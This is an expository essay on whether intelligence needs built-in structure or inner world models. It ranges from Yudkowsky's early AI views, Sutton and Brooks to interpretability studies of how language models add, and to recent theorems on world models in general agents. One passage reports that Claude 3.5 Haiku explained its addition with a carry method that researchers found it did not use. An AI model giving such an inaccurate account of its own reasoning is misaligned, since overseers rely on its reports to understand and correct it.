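| Thoughts | Temporary combinations of concepts | "The bridge may be closed" |
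| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that explain, predict or plan | Working out another route |

Yudkowsky asked readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb, to show how much happens between these levels. He saw a glass pyramid with smooth edges. His brain had to take the shape from "triangular" and ignore the word's other associations, turn the flat triangle into a solid object, and round off the edges because sharp glass cuts people. This took less than a second, and he could observe almost none of it. He offered the exercise as an illustration, not as evidence, but it explains why he thought a concept needed enough internal structure to change a mental picture.

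Many AI programs of the time used semantic networks, which stored concepts as bare labels with links between them. If someone replaced all the labels with random codes, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant "hamburger" or "chair". Yudkowsky thought AI's most damaging mistake was programming a high-level process without the levels beneath it. Someone who can picture a journey from A to B and then from B to C can see that it leads from A to C, but a program that can't picture journeys must store that fact, along with an endless list of others like it.

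Yudkowsky compared this to addition. A computer chip can add any two 32-bit numbers because it treats each as a row of 32 ones and zeros and combines the rows by simple rules. Engineers who didn't know this might try to store every sum separately, which would take 2³² × 2³² entries, or about 18 billion billion. He admitted that the comparison didn't prove that AI's troubles came from the same mistake. He also thought that a table of sums would be less hopeless than a semantic network, because someone who studied its patterns could work out that it was about addition.

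Yudkowsky thought the second-worst mistake in building an AI was to program by hand what it should learn. Evolution gave people the ability to detect edges and motion, but they learn about butterflies by seeing them. A programmer's butterfly concept would be poorer than a learned one and would lack its connections to other concepts. He therefore wanted an AI to form its own concepts from experience, though he expected programmers to design its senses and the levels of its mind that used what it had learned.

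### From a toolbox to a law

After Yudkowsky put a draft of the paper online, a reader named Emil Gilliam suggested that his AI was too much like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that human engineers would not understand a completely alien design well enough to build it. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he dismissed this reply as an excuse. He wrote that people who don't understand flight suppose that a flying machine needs feathers.

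He changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced the future towards a particular outcome without thinking or evolving. Until then he had contrasted human intelligence with natural selection. The effect gave him a third example, and he decided that all three were kinds of optimization process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He now pictured an AI as a model of the world and a utility function, which together turn incoming information into instructions. He concluded that an AI goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

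Probability theory was the other part of the change. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) begins with a puzzle. A mathematician says she has two children, you ask whether at least one is a boy, and she says yes. What is the probability that both are boys? Among families with two children, a quarter have two boys, half have one of each and a quarter have two girls. Her answer rules out only the last group, so the probability is 1/3.

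Someone gave Yudkowsky a slightly different version, in which the mathematician volunteers that at least one of her children is a boy. A mother with one of each could just as easily have mentioned the girl, so he gave her remark a probability of 1/2 in that case:

P(two boys | her remark) = (1 × 1/4) / (1 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

The other person said that orthodox statisticians would still answer 1/3, because any probability for what the mother chooses to mention is subjective. Yudkowsky replied that they were using such a probability anyway, because they had assumed that a mother with a boy and a girl would always mention the boy.

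At this stage Yudkowsky still regarded Bayes' rule as one good tool among many. A few years earlier he had refused to define intelligence mathematically. He explains in *My Best and Worst Mistake* that he refused because AI researchers would define it as something like logical reasoning, build a crude program that did that, and announce that they had created intelligence.

*Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, persuaded Yudkowsky that probability theory was a law. Jaynes solved each problem in several legitimate ways and got the same answer every time. When other people had reached a different answer, he found the step where they went wrong. Yudkowsky concluded that a mind may have to approximate the rules of probability because exact calculation takes too long, but that approximating always loses some accuracy. He threw out his old theories of AI and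 began to study probability and decision theory, hoping to extend them to minds that can examine and modify themselves.

His strongest statement of the new view came in February 2008, in *Searching for Bayes-Structure*. According to the LessWrong summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Searching for Bayes-Structure*, any mind that arrives at true beliefs must be doing something "at least vaguely Bayesian", unless it breaks the second law of thermodynamics. The original post starts from the idea that knowledge is mutual information between a mind and its surroundings. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another.

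For a driver whose bridge is open half the time, a perfect radio report would supply 1 bit about the bridge. A report that is right 80 percent of the time supplies:

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

Nobody can get more than 0.28 bits of information about the bridge from the report, however cleverly they reason. To learn more, they need another source of evidence.

The word "vaguely" makes Yudkowsky's claim much easier to defend. A program that looks up answers in a table can be right every time without weighing any evidence, if a well-informed programmer filled in the table. The claim holds here only if it covers everything that produced the answer, including the programmer.

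Yudkowsky's new view also seems to conflict with his old one, since in 2002 he had warned against looking for a single principle and by 2008 he had a single standard for every mind. Marr's levels reduce the conflict, because Bayes' rule and expected utility describe what a mind should compute, and computing an approximation could still take many different parts. But Yudkowsky now had the builder start from the standard instead of the parts. One reader of *My Naturalistic Awakening* objected that the ease of describing a utility maximizer was no reason to build one, since human values might not fit the formula. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't regard humans as expected-utility maximizers, and that he had written about aims for a Friendly AI, such as preserving people's self-determination, that are hard to express in terms of expected utility.

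### Artificial addition

In November 2007, Yudkowsky turned the 2002 comparison with addition into a parable. *Artificial Addition* describes a world where people have evolved the ability to add but have no idea how they do it. Experts have typed a huge table of sums into the calculators, but it only covers numbers up to one hundred, so if you enter two hundred plus two hundred, you get an error message. The best authorities think it will be at least a century before a calculator can add as well as a twelve-year-old.

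The people Yudkowsky imagines propose many ways to build a better adding machine, but none of them tries to discover what addition is. Some want to store more sums, or to build a machine that learns the relations between numbers by looking at sets of apples. Others want a machine that can read, so that it can pick up sums from the Web. Some would evolve an adder, some are waiting for computers as powerful as the brain, and some would scan a brain and copy it. Another group proposes to train neural networks, which they say can learn to do things "without knowing how they do them".

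Yudkowsky concluded that a machine repeating "twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven" because someone told it so can't work out the next sum for itself. He also concluded that when researchers lack a basic insight, clever workarounds will fail, and that without the insight the researchers can't see why.

His real example of such an insight was the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities. If your burglar alarm goes off, you conclude there was probably a burglar. If you then learn there was a small earthquake, you change your mind. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more, so researchers invented dozens of special logics that allow new information to overturn a conclusion.

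Probability theory handles the case without any patches. Suppose the chance of a burglary on a given night is 2 percent and the chance of an earthquake is 0.5 percent, independently of each other. The alarm goes off if either happens and never otherwise. Then:

P(burglary | alarm) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005) ≈ 80%

Once you know about the earthquake, which would have set off the alarm anyway, the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary, and the probability of one drops back to 2 percent.

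Pearl's work shows that an insight can replace years of patching, but one success doesn't prove that every hard problem requires such an insight. The parable is persuasive partly because its readers already know the simple method that its characters are missing. In 2007, nobody knew whether a comparably simple method existed for intelligence. One commenter asked Yudkowsky what tangible AI results his own superior method had produced. Another said that even someone shooting blindly at a distant target is more likely to hit it than someone who doesn't shoot. A third replied that the target was like the apple on the head of William Tell's son, because a near miss could be very unfortunate.

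### Deep insights or a lot of content?

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on Overcoming Bias how AI would develop as it approached human ability. Yudkowsky thought that a small team with the right insights might build an AI that improved itself so quickly that it surpassed everyone else. Hanson thought that most of a mind's ability comes from the enormous stock of facts, skills and small tricks it has accumulated, which he called its content. He doubted that a few insights would be enough, because a team can't acquire all that content at once and much of it comes from other people. He argued that most economic growth also comes from many modest innovations that people copy and trade.

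Hanson also took a lesson from Lenat, who had concluded after EURISKO that programs learn slowly because they know little. Lenat's next project, Cyc, employed people to enter everyday knowledge by hand until the program knew enough to learn from reading. Hanson admired Cyc, although it looked much like the first plan in Yudkowsky's parable.

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, Yudkowsky recalls meeting a man who loved neural networks because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it can't be what makes a network work. He added that anyone who built an AI without understanding it would have no grounds for expecting it to behave well.

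The first reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the builder has to understand the result. Farmers bred faster horses for centuries without knowing genetics. Natural selection, Yudkowsky's own favourite example, also produced human intelligence without understanding anything. He could answer that selection took hundreds of millions of years, so the question was whether people could do something similar much faster.

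### What happened instead

The most capable general systems today are large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), people don't program such models directly, and the developers don't understand how the models do most of what they do. The standard training method is gradient descent. A computer measures how wrong the network's prediction was, changes each internal number slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction less wrong, and repeats this an enormous number of times.

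Several plans that Yudkowsky had listed in the parable as ways of avoiding the real problem turned out to be roughly right. Developers trained neural networks without knowing how they would work, had them learn from text on the Web, and used far more computing power. In a later note to *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Yudkowsky tells modern readers that its imaginary AI dates from a time when people occasionally designed AIs, and was not "gradient-descended".

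The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known explanation of this outcome in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had all tried to program their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress levelled off, and search or learning on a much larger scale overtook these systems.

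Sutton agreed with Yudkowsky's 2002 view that the contents of a mind are hopelessly complex, but drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He thought people should stop trying to build in those contents and build only methods that can discover them. A simple learning procedure can produce a complicated mind, as natural selection did. Yudkowsky's argument that intelligence has no single essence therefore doesn't count against using a single training method.

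Sutton chose his examples after they had succeeded, and he doesn't argue that any simple method will work with enough computing power. Researchers had to find network designs that trained well. Those insights were mostly about how to make networks learn, and didn't require a theory of what intelligence is.

Hanson's view did better in one respect, because a language model absorbs a vast amount of content that other people wrote. But it does so by a general method, without the years of manual data entry that went into Cyc. Neither man expected that combination to come first. Their larger disagreement, over whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world, doesn't depend on this.

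Yudkowsky's other objection to the man who loved neural networks also still holds. He warned that people wouldn't be able to predict what such a system would do in a new situation. Although training has shown that people can create ability without understanding it, it hasn't shown that they can make those predictions.

### Does Bayes' rule apply to a trained network?

Defenders of the Bayesian view can reply that a law can hold without anyone programming it. If a network's only information about the bridge is a report that is right 80 percent of the time, training cannot make the network right more often than that. The limit of 0.28 bits applies to both networks and drivers.

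Training also pushes a network towards accurate probabilities. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and its usual penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a network is trained with the same penalty to predict whether the bridge is open after reports that it is, and the bridge is open on 80 percent of those mornings. If the network always gives "open" a probability of 50 percent, its average penalty is 1 bit. If it is overconfident and gives 99 percent, the average is about 1.34 bits. The lowest possible average, about 0.72 bits, comes from giving 80 percent, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. Gradient descent can therefore move a network towards that answer without the rule being programmed in.

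This supports the idea that a successful predictor's results will approximate Bayesian reasoning, at least on cases like those it trained on. It doesn't show that the network contains anything like Bayes' formula. The idea is also little help in choosing how to build an AI. The second law of thermodynamics limits every engine, but knowing only that law isn't enough to design an engine or to predict whether steam or petrol would power the first cars. Yudkowsky had good reason to treat probability theory as a standard for judging any mind, but his expectation that a builder would have to start from that standard turned out to be wrong.

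### Finding the algorithm afterwards

Researchers can now look for the algorithms that training has produced, and addition has become one of their test cases. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind modern language models, to add whole numbers. They found that it split each problem into parallel streams, one for each digit, and used different algorithms for different positions. They also identified and explained a rare type of sum on which it did badly. One group in the parable promised almost exactly this, a program that learns arithmetic without its creators knowing how, but in this case the researchers later worked out how the program did it.

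A more surprising case comes from a model that was not built for arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They looked for "features", patterns of activity that respond to a recognisable idea, and traced how these influenced one another as the model answered problems, including 36 + 59.

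The model computed the sum along two paths at once. One path estimated the total, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and something like a memorised table to determine that the total ended in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This method doesn't need a carried 1, because the approximate path handles the tens. It also needs far less storage than the calculators in the parable. A table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 would have 10,000 entries, but a table for the last digits needs only 100.

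When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, and learned to do it by a separate process. In Marr's terms, Claude's explanation gave the right computation but the wrong algorithm. Yudkowsky had warned in 2002 that people can't observe most of the steps in their own thinking either, which is why he gave little weight to what he noticed while picturing the light bulb.

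The same features were also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It in effect added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature were doing the addition. In another test, the model had to calculate (4 + 5) × 3. The features for 4 + 5 normally push it towards answering 9, but here they also passed the 9 on to a further step, and the model answered 27.

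The researchers traced these steps in a simplified copy of the model, which matches the original imperfectly, and then checked their conclusions by altering the original. They say their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only a small part of what happens in the model. The published examples are successes, so the rest of the model may be less orderly than the part that does addition.

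According to Subhash, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. A number's distance along the spring reflects its size, and its position around the coil reflects where it falls in a repeating cycle. A model adds two numbers by combining their positions, much as one adds angles on a clock face. On a dial marked from 0 to 9, for example, 36 is six-tenths of the way round and 59 is nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of the sum. The helix may be another description of the split that Lindsey and colleagues found, with the coil supplying the last digit and the length supplying the rough size, although they studied a different model.

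Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, found a similar use of circles in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to make 14, and turns 14 back into February. It seems to use the same addition mechanism for several other tasks with a similar structure. The engineers in Yudkowsky's parable could not get past a table of stored sums because they treated each number as a label with no internal structure. Llama's numbers have an internal structure that makes addition possible, as Yudkowsky had said they must, but gradient descent found it before any of the model's builders did.

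## Whether intelligent action needs an inner model of the world

Several critics of early AI concluded that people and animals guide most skilled action by perceiving the world as they act, and usually don't need an inner model of it. A person crossing a room, for example, can keep looking at the room. A network that adds 36 and 59, by contrast, has to represent the two numbers internally, because it has no other source of information about them after it processes the question. If the critics are right, the driver who plans her route from a street map is a poor example of how people and animals normally act.

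### Robots without maps

In the late 1960s, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built a robot called Shakey. It turned camera images into a description of its surroundings, used the description to make a plan, and then carried out the plan. It was slow and worked only in rooms the engineers had prepared. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the description was the problem. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he described robots built in layers. The lowest layer steers the robot away from obstacles, the next makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places it can see. Each layer connects sensors to motors, and no central program assembles a picture of the room.

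One of these robots, Herbert, collected drink cans from offices at MIT. Its arm began to move whenever the wheels had stopped, and its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. The part that looked for cans and drove Herbert up to them sent no message to the arm. A person could therefore put a can in Herbert's hand, and it would carry the can away as if it had found it. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", because the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot only has to sense it often enough.

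This argument is strong where it applies. Herbert has no map to go out of date, so it can't be misled the way the driver can when her map shows a bridge that has fallen. Brooks also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move and sense well than to add human reasoning, which suggests that moving and sensing are harder than reasoning.

But looking works only for what is in view, so a map becomes useful when a robot has to act on something it can't currently see. Maja Matarić, working in Brooks's own laboratory, built a robot called Toto that could return to places it had visited by storing landmarks and the connections between them. Robot vacuum cleaners later began using maps too. The first Roomba, which Brooks's company iRobot launched in 2002, covered a floor by spiralling and bouncing off the furniture. The Roomba 980 of 2015 built a map, which let it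 clean in rows and, after recharging, go back to where it had stopped.

### Skill without deliberation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reached a similar view by looking at experts. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described a learner driver who changes gear at a set speed because the instructor said so. An expert driver changes gear when the situation calls for it, and usually couldn't state a rule. On Dreyfus's account, the expert sees the situation as similar to thousands of others and responds to it directly, rather than applying the learner's rules faster. He says she feels a slight tension when something is off.

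The brothers tested this on an international chess master, Julio Kaplan. He added numbers he heard at about one per second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own, even though the sums should have kept his analytical mind busy. The test involved only one player and bears on conscious analysis. Kaplan's brain could still have been predicting his opponent's replies without his noticing, just as Yudkowsky could picture a triangular light bulb without observing how he did it.

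Philip Agre and David Chapman, two graduate students at MIT, tried to build a program along these lines. Their Pengi (1987) played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees that try to sting it. Pengi kept track only of things that mattered to what it was doing, using labels such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am about to kick", whereas a conventional planner would have listed every block and bee with its position. When the penguin turned to a different bee, the same label applied to the new one, so the program needed no separate rule for each bee. It made no plans and chose every move from what was currently on the screen.

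Pengi played in nearly real time, but Agre and Chapman admitted that it played badly. The whole board was also in view, and the designers had built their knowledge of sliding blocks into its rules. A program can act well without a model of the world if its programmer uses one to write its rules.

Chapman has since defended a broader position on his website, Meaningness. He holds that skills are patterns of interaction between a person and their surroundings, with causes and effects passing in and out of the head many times a second. For example, people do sums with pencil and paper, and programmers keep glancing back at their code. He also argues that because a neuron takes about 10 milliseconds to do anything, mental operations that take about 100 milliseconds have time for only about ten steps in a row. This probably rules out long chains of logical inference in such operations, but not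 a model that many neurons use at once. It also leaves room for slower planning, since the driver can spend a minute on her route. Chapman says that there are no doubt mechanisms in the head, but he doubts that anyone knows enough about them to improve people's reasoning.

### How to catch a ball

The critics' best example is a fielder running to catch a high ball. He could in principle estimate the ball's speed, angle and spin, predict where it will land and run there. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer describes a much simpler method in *Gut Feelings* (2007). Once the ball is high in the air, the fielder fixes his eyes on it, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays the same.

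Trigonometry explains why this works:

distance to the point below the ball = height of the ball / tan(angle of gaze)

When a fielder looks up at a ball at an angle of 45 degrees, its height above his eye level equals its distance from him along the ground, so a ball 20 metres up is 20 metres away. If he keeps that angle as the ball falls, it is 5 metres away when it is 5 metres up, and the distance reaches zero when the height does. He therefore arrives at the same time as the ball, without having known where it would land.

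While the ball is still rising, the angle has to rise too. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out how fast. Ignoring air resistance, a fielder who is already standing in the right place will see

tan(angle of gaze) = g × t / (2v)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is the time since the hit and v is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent therefore rises at a steady rate. If it speeds up, the ball will land behind him and he should back away. If it slows down, he should run in. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes (1996) filmed fielders and found that they did run in a way that kept the rate nearly steady. The fielders also reached the ball while still moving. Someone who had predicted the landing point could have run there and waited.

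This is good evidence that a person can perform a difficult task without predicting its outcome, but it doesn't quite rule out that the person is using a model. *Catching Heuristics Are Optimal Control Policies* (Belousov et al., 2016) describes a simulated catcher with a model of the ball's flight, and calculates its best strategy when its eyesight is noisy and its reactions are slow. When the catcher had time to keep watching the ball, the best strategy looked like the known rules of thumb. When it had too little time, the best strategy was to predict the landing point and run there. Film of a fielder making an easy catch therefore fits both theories, and hard catches are more useful for telling them apart.

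### When ignoring information helps

Gigerenzer also argues that a detailed model can predict worse than a crude rule. *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), which he wrote with Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein, compares methods on 20 real data sets, using questions such as which of two schools has the higher dropout rate. One method, "take the best", checks clues from most to least reliable and stops at the first one on which the two options differ. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives every clue a weight. The researchers fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half.

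| Method | Clues used on average | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression described the old data better and predicted the new data worse. The reason lies in how errors arise:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is a method's systematic error, and variance is how much its estimates differ from one sample to another. Suppose a driver wants to estimate the average journey time on each of two roads. The true averages are 30 and 34 minutes, and single trips vary around them with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. She has driven each road four times. If she averages each road's trips separately, she has no bias, but the variance is 100 / 4, so her expected squared error is 25. If she averages all eight trips together, her estimate for each road is off by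 2 minutes on average, which adds 2² = 4 to the expected squared error, but the variance falls to 100 / 8, so the total is 16.5. Averaging all the trips together gives the lower expected error until she has driven each road more than 12 times.

This result supports small models over large ones when data are scarce. It doesn't support having no model, since "both roads take about the same time" is still a belief about the roads. The driver could do slightly better than either method by starting from the joint average and moving about a quarter of the way towards each road's own average, which gives an expected error of about 15.5. To know that a quarter is right, she needs some idea of how much two such roads usually differ, which a Bayesian would call a prior. With the crude method, she can decide when to leave home but not which road to take.

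### Conant and Ashby's theorem

Defenders of inner models have tried to prove that capable systems must have them. The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). Engineers had treated modelling as one option among many, but Conant and Ashby claimed that it was necessary. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to be efficient at keeping its owner alive.

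In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator responds to a disturbance, and the two together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. For example, a heating system that has to keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees might be able to run either a gas heater or an electric one on cold nights, with the same result. If it picks between them at random, it regulates perfectly well but is needlessly complicated. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same weather in the same way. They called such a regulator a model because its responses correspond to states of the weather.

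The theorem proves much less than the paper's title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that it covers only regulators without unnecessary complexity, so the random heater is a good regulator but, by this definition, not a model. The theorem can also count a regulator as a model when it contains no information about the weather. If a greenhouse is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees by itself, the simplest good regulator does nothing in any weather, and it still counts as a model.

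Virgo and colleagues then prove their own theorem, which covers every good regulator. When the system is in a given state, an observer can interpret it as believing that its surroundings are in one of the conditions that, together with that state, will keep things within the desired limits for ever. These "beliefs" change with new input as a reasonable person's would. The theorem applies to a detective, whose beliefs narrow as clues come in, but also to a doorstop, which has only one state and so one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that such models can be trivial. They also say that the model belongs partly to the observer, so their theorem can't show that the system predicts anything for itself.

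### The 2025 theorem

A more demanding result comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which examines whether an agent could become good at many tasks without learning how its environment works. The environment in the paper has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and these probabilities never change. The paper defines a world-model as a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

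The agent receives goals such as "get to the bridge, then cross it, then return to the depot". A goal can also offer a choice between sequences, and its depth, n, is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent is allowed a failure rate, d, which means that on every goal up to depth n it succeeds at least (1 − d) times as often as the best possible agent.

The proof uses either-or goals to extract the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a delivery robot has probability P of crossing a bridge on each attempt, and an observer wants to know P. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then get across at most r times in ten attempts, or press the right button and then get across more than r times. The robot can't affect how often it gets across, so it should press the button for the more likely result.

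If P is 0.7 and r is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of about 65 percent, so a perfect robot presses the right-hand button. If r is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of about 62 percent, so it presses the left-hand button. An observer who sees it switch at 7 can estimate that P is about 0.7. An imperfect robot may press the wrong button when the two results are almost equally likely, which makes the switching point less exact but doesn't move it far.

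Richens and colleagues proved that an estimate obtained in this way, P̂, satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

If an action works half the time (P = 0.5) and the agent always does as well as the best possible one (d = 0), the error is at most √(0.5 / (n − 1)). This is 0.1 for goals of depth n = 51 and 0.05 for n = 201, so halving this bound takes about four times the depth. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, it needs to handle goals of depth 101 for the bound to fall to 0.1.

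The bound is weak for rare events. If a bridge collapses on one day in a thousand, the error at depth 51 could be about 0.006, six times the probability of a collapse. An agent can therefore be very capable without knowing whether something rare ever happens.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on longer and longer records of random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

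### Agents with only immediate goals

The theorem requires n to be greater than 1, and Richens and colleagues proved separately that this condition matters. If an agent only ever has to reach a goal on its next move, it should choose an action that works 60 percent of the time over one that works 30 percent of the time. It should make the same choice if the figures are 90 and 10 percent. The agent has to know which action is best but not how likely it is to work, so even a perfect agent's choices put no useful limit on any of the probabilities.

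With longer goals the exact probabilities start to matter, because the agent has to compare a chain of unlikely steps with an alternative. Brooks's robots and the gaze rule are not counterexamples to the theorem. Herbert's arm reacts to the wheels stopping and its hand to a broken beam, and neither reaction requires looking further ahead. The fielder has a longer task, but he has only one, and the theorem is about agents that can take on many different goals.

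Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and other researchers have begun to cite their theorem this way. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for instance, takes it to show that world-models are necessary for general-purpose agents, not just useful. But the theorem places a strong condition on the agent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so it is unrealistic to assume that they do nearly as well as possible everywhere. One weak spot can invalidate a worst-case guarantee even if the agent rarely encounters it.

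The goals in the proof are also odd. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, describes goals of this type as bets, and it isn't surprising that an agent that bets well on how often a bridge is open must have information about how often it is open. Nayebi shows that the agent only has to do well on average for the result to hold. If one bet wins 80 percent of the time and the alternative 20 percent, an agent whose success rate is within 7.5 percent of the best possible picks the wrong bet at most one time in ten. But he adds that no theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test.

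### When the agent can't see everything

The original proof assumed that the agent always knows which state it is in and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. The failure rate must now be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two buttons by tossing a coin will succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its behaviour will reveal nothing.

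Cifuentes also found simpler goals that serve the same purpose for an agent that doesn't choose at random. The robot might have to choose between crossing the bridge several times in a row and failing to cross it once. Suppose a perfect robot prefers the crossings when it needs seven in a row but prefers the single failure when it would need eight. Then P⁷ is at least 1 − P and P⁸ is at most 1 − P, so P is between about 0.797 and 0.812. A choice between these two sequences is much more realistic than a bet on "at most six out of ten".

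The extension to hidden states is less impressive than it sounds. Cifuentes points out that in his proof the best strategy, after the first button, is to move around at random until the required events happen. The agent therefore needs to know the odds but not how to get anywhere. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. The result could fail if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe. For example, if every state looked the same, a perfect agent wouldn't need to know the real probabilities.

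Nayebi agrees that good performance with hidden states doesn't by itself reveal how those states change, but he argues that it requires an agent's memory to distinguish histories that call for different bets. If a driver's next choice depends on a radio report about a bridge, she must be in a different internal state after hearing that it is closed than after hearing that it is open. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also focuses on memory. In the earlier theorems, the agent is told which task it faces, and the observer recovers the model by changing the task. If the agent isn't told its task, any information it has about its world must be in its memory.

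### A model that nobody consults

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a model exists in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. The second claim would be much stronger. For example, a printed table could list the correct button for every value of r from 0 to 10. Anyone who finds the row where "right" changes to "left" can work out that P is about 0.7. But no row contains the number 0.7, and a robot that follows the table can't use it to predict tomorrow's crossing.

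The theorem guarantees only a table like this, which isn't a world-model in the rationalists' sense. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people use the term for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a model. Some of the dispute is about which of these should count as a world-model.

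There is still good reason to expect a very general agent to use more than a table. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action combinations, and any set of those combinations could be a goal. That makes 2¹⁰⁰ goals, more than 10³⁰, without counting goals that require doing things in order. No brain or computer could store an answer for each. A system that handles new goals has to produce its answers from something smaller that the answers have in common, and facts about what leads to what are an obvious candidate. This argument from economy is not a proof, because a system could find some other shortcut, so researchers have to test real systems to find out what they do.

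### Rats and detours

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) trained rats in a maze with a short, a medium and a long route to food. The short and medium routes shared their last stretch. When the researchers blocked the short route before that stretch, the rats turned back and took the medium one. When they blocked the shared stretch, which closed both routes, most of the rats went straight to the long one. A rat that had only learned to prefer the routes in order would have tried the medium route next.

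In 1946, Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and opened 18 new paths that fanned out. About 36 percent of the rats chose the path that ran almost directly to where the food had been, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. But a lamp had stood near the food throughout, so the rats could have been heading for the light. Tolman concluded that rats have a "cognitive map". Edwin Guthrie objected that "the charts do not control the movements of the ship", meaning that a map doesn't explain behaviour unless something in the rat uses it.

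Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, apply the same objection to modern neuroscience. Researchers can often work out an animal's location from recordings of its brain cells, but Guest and Martin argue that this doesn't show what the animal itself uses. A theory explains nothing if it requires a small person inside the head to read the brain's map.

Two later experiments partly answer this question. John Widloski and David Foster (2022) recorded from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, while rats looked for food in an arena whose barriers moved between sessions. When a rat pauses, cells there can fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through the arena. After each change, these sequences soon traced paths around the new barriers. This is what one would expect if the rat updates an inner model, but it is only a correlation.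 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues (2012) disrupted the bursts of activity in which such sequences occur. The rats got worse at choosing the next arm of a maze when the choice depended on where they had just been, but not at returning to the centre. The bursts evidently contribute to memory-guided choice, although the experiment can't show that they do so through the paths they trace.

### The two-step task

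Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a test that separates model-based from model-free choice in people. Seventeen volunteers each made about 200 pairs of choices. In each pair, the volunteer first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a first room 70 percent of the time and to a second room 30 percent of the time, and the other symbol did the reverse. In the room, the volunteer made a second choice that might win money, and the chances of winning drifted slowly.

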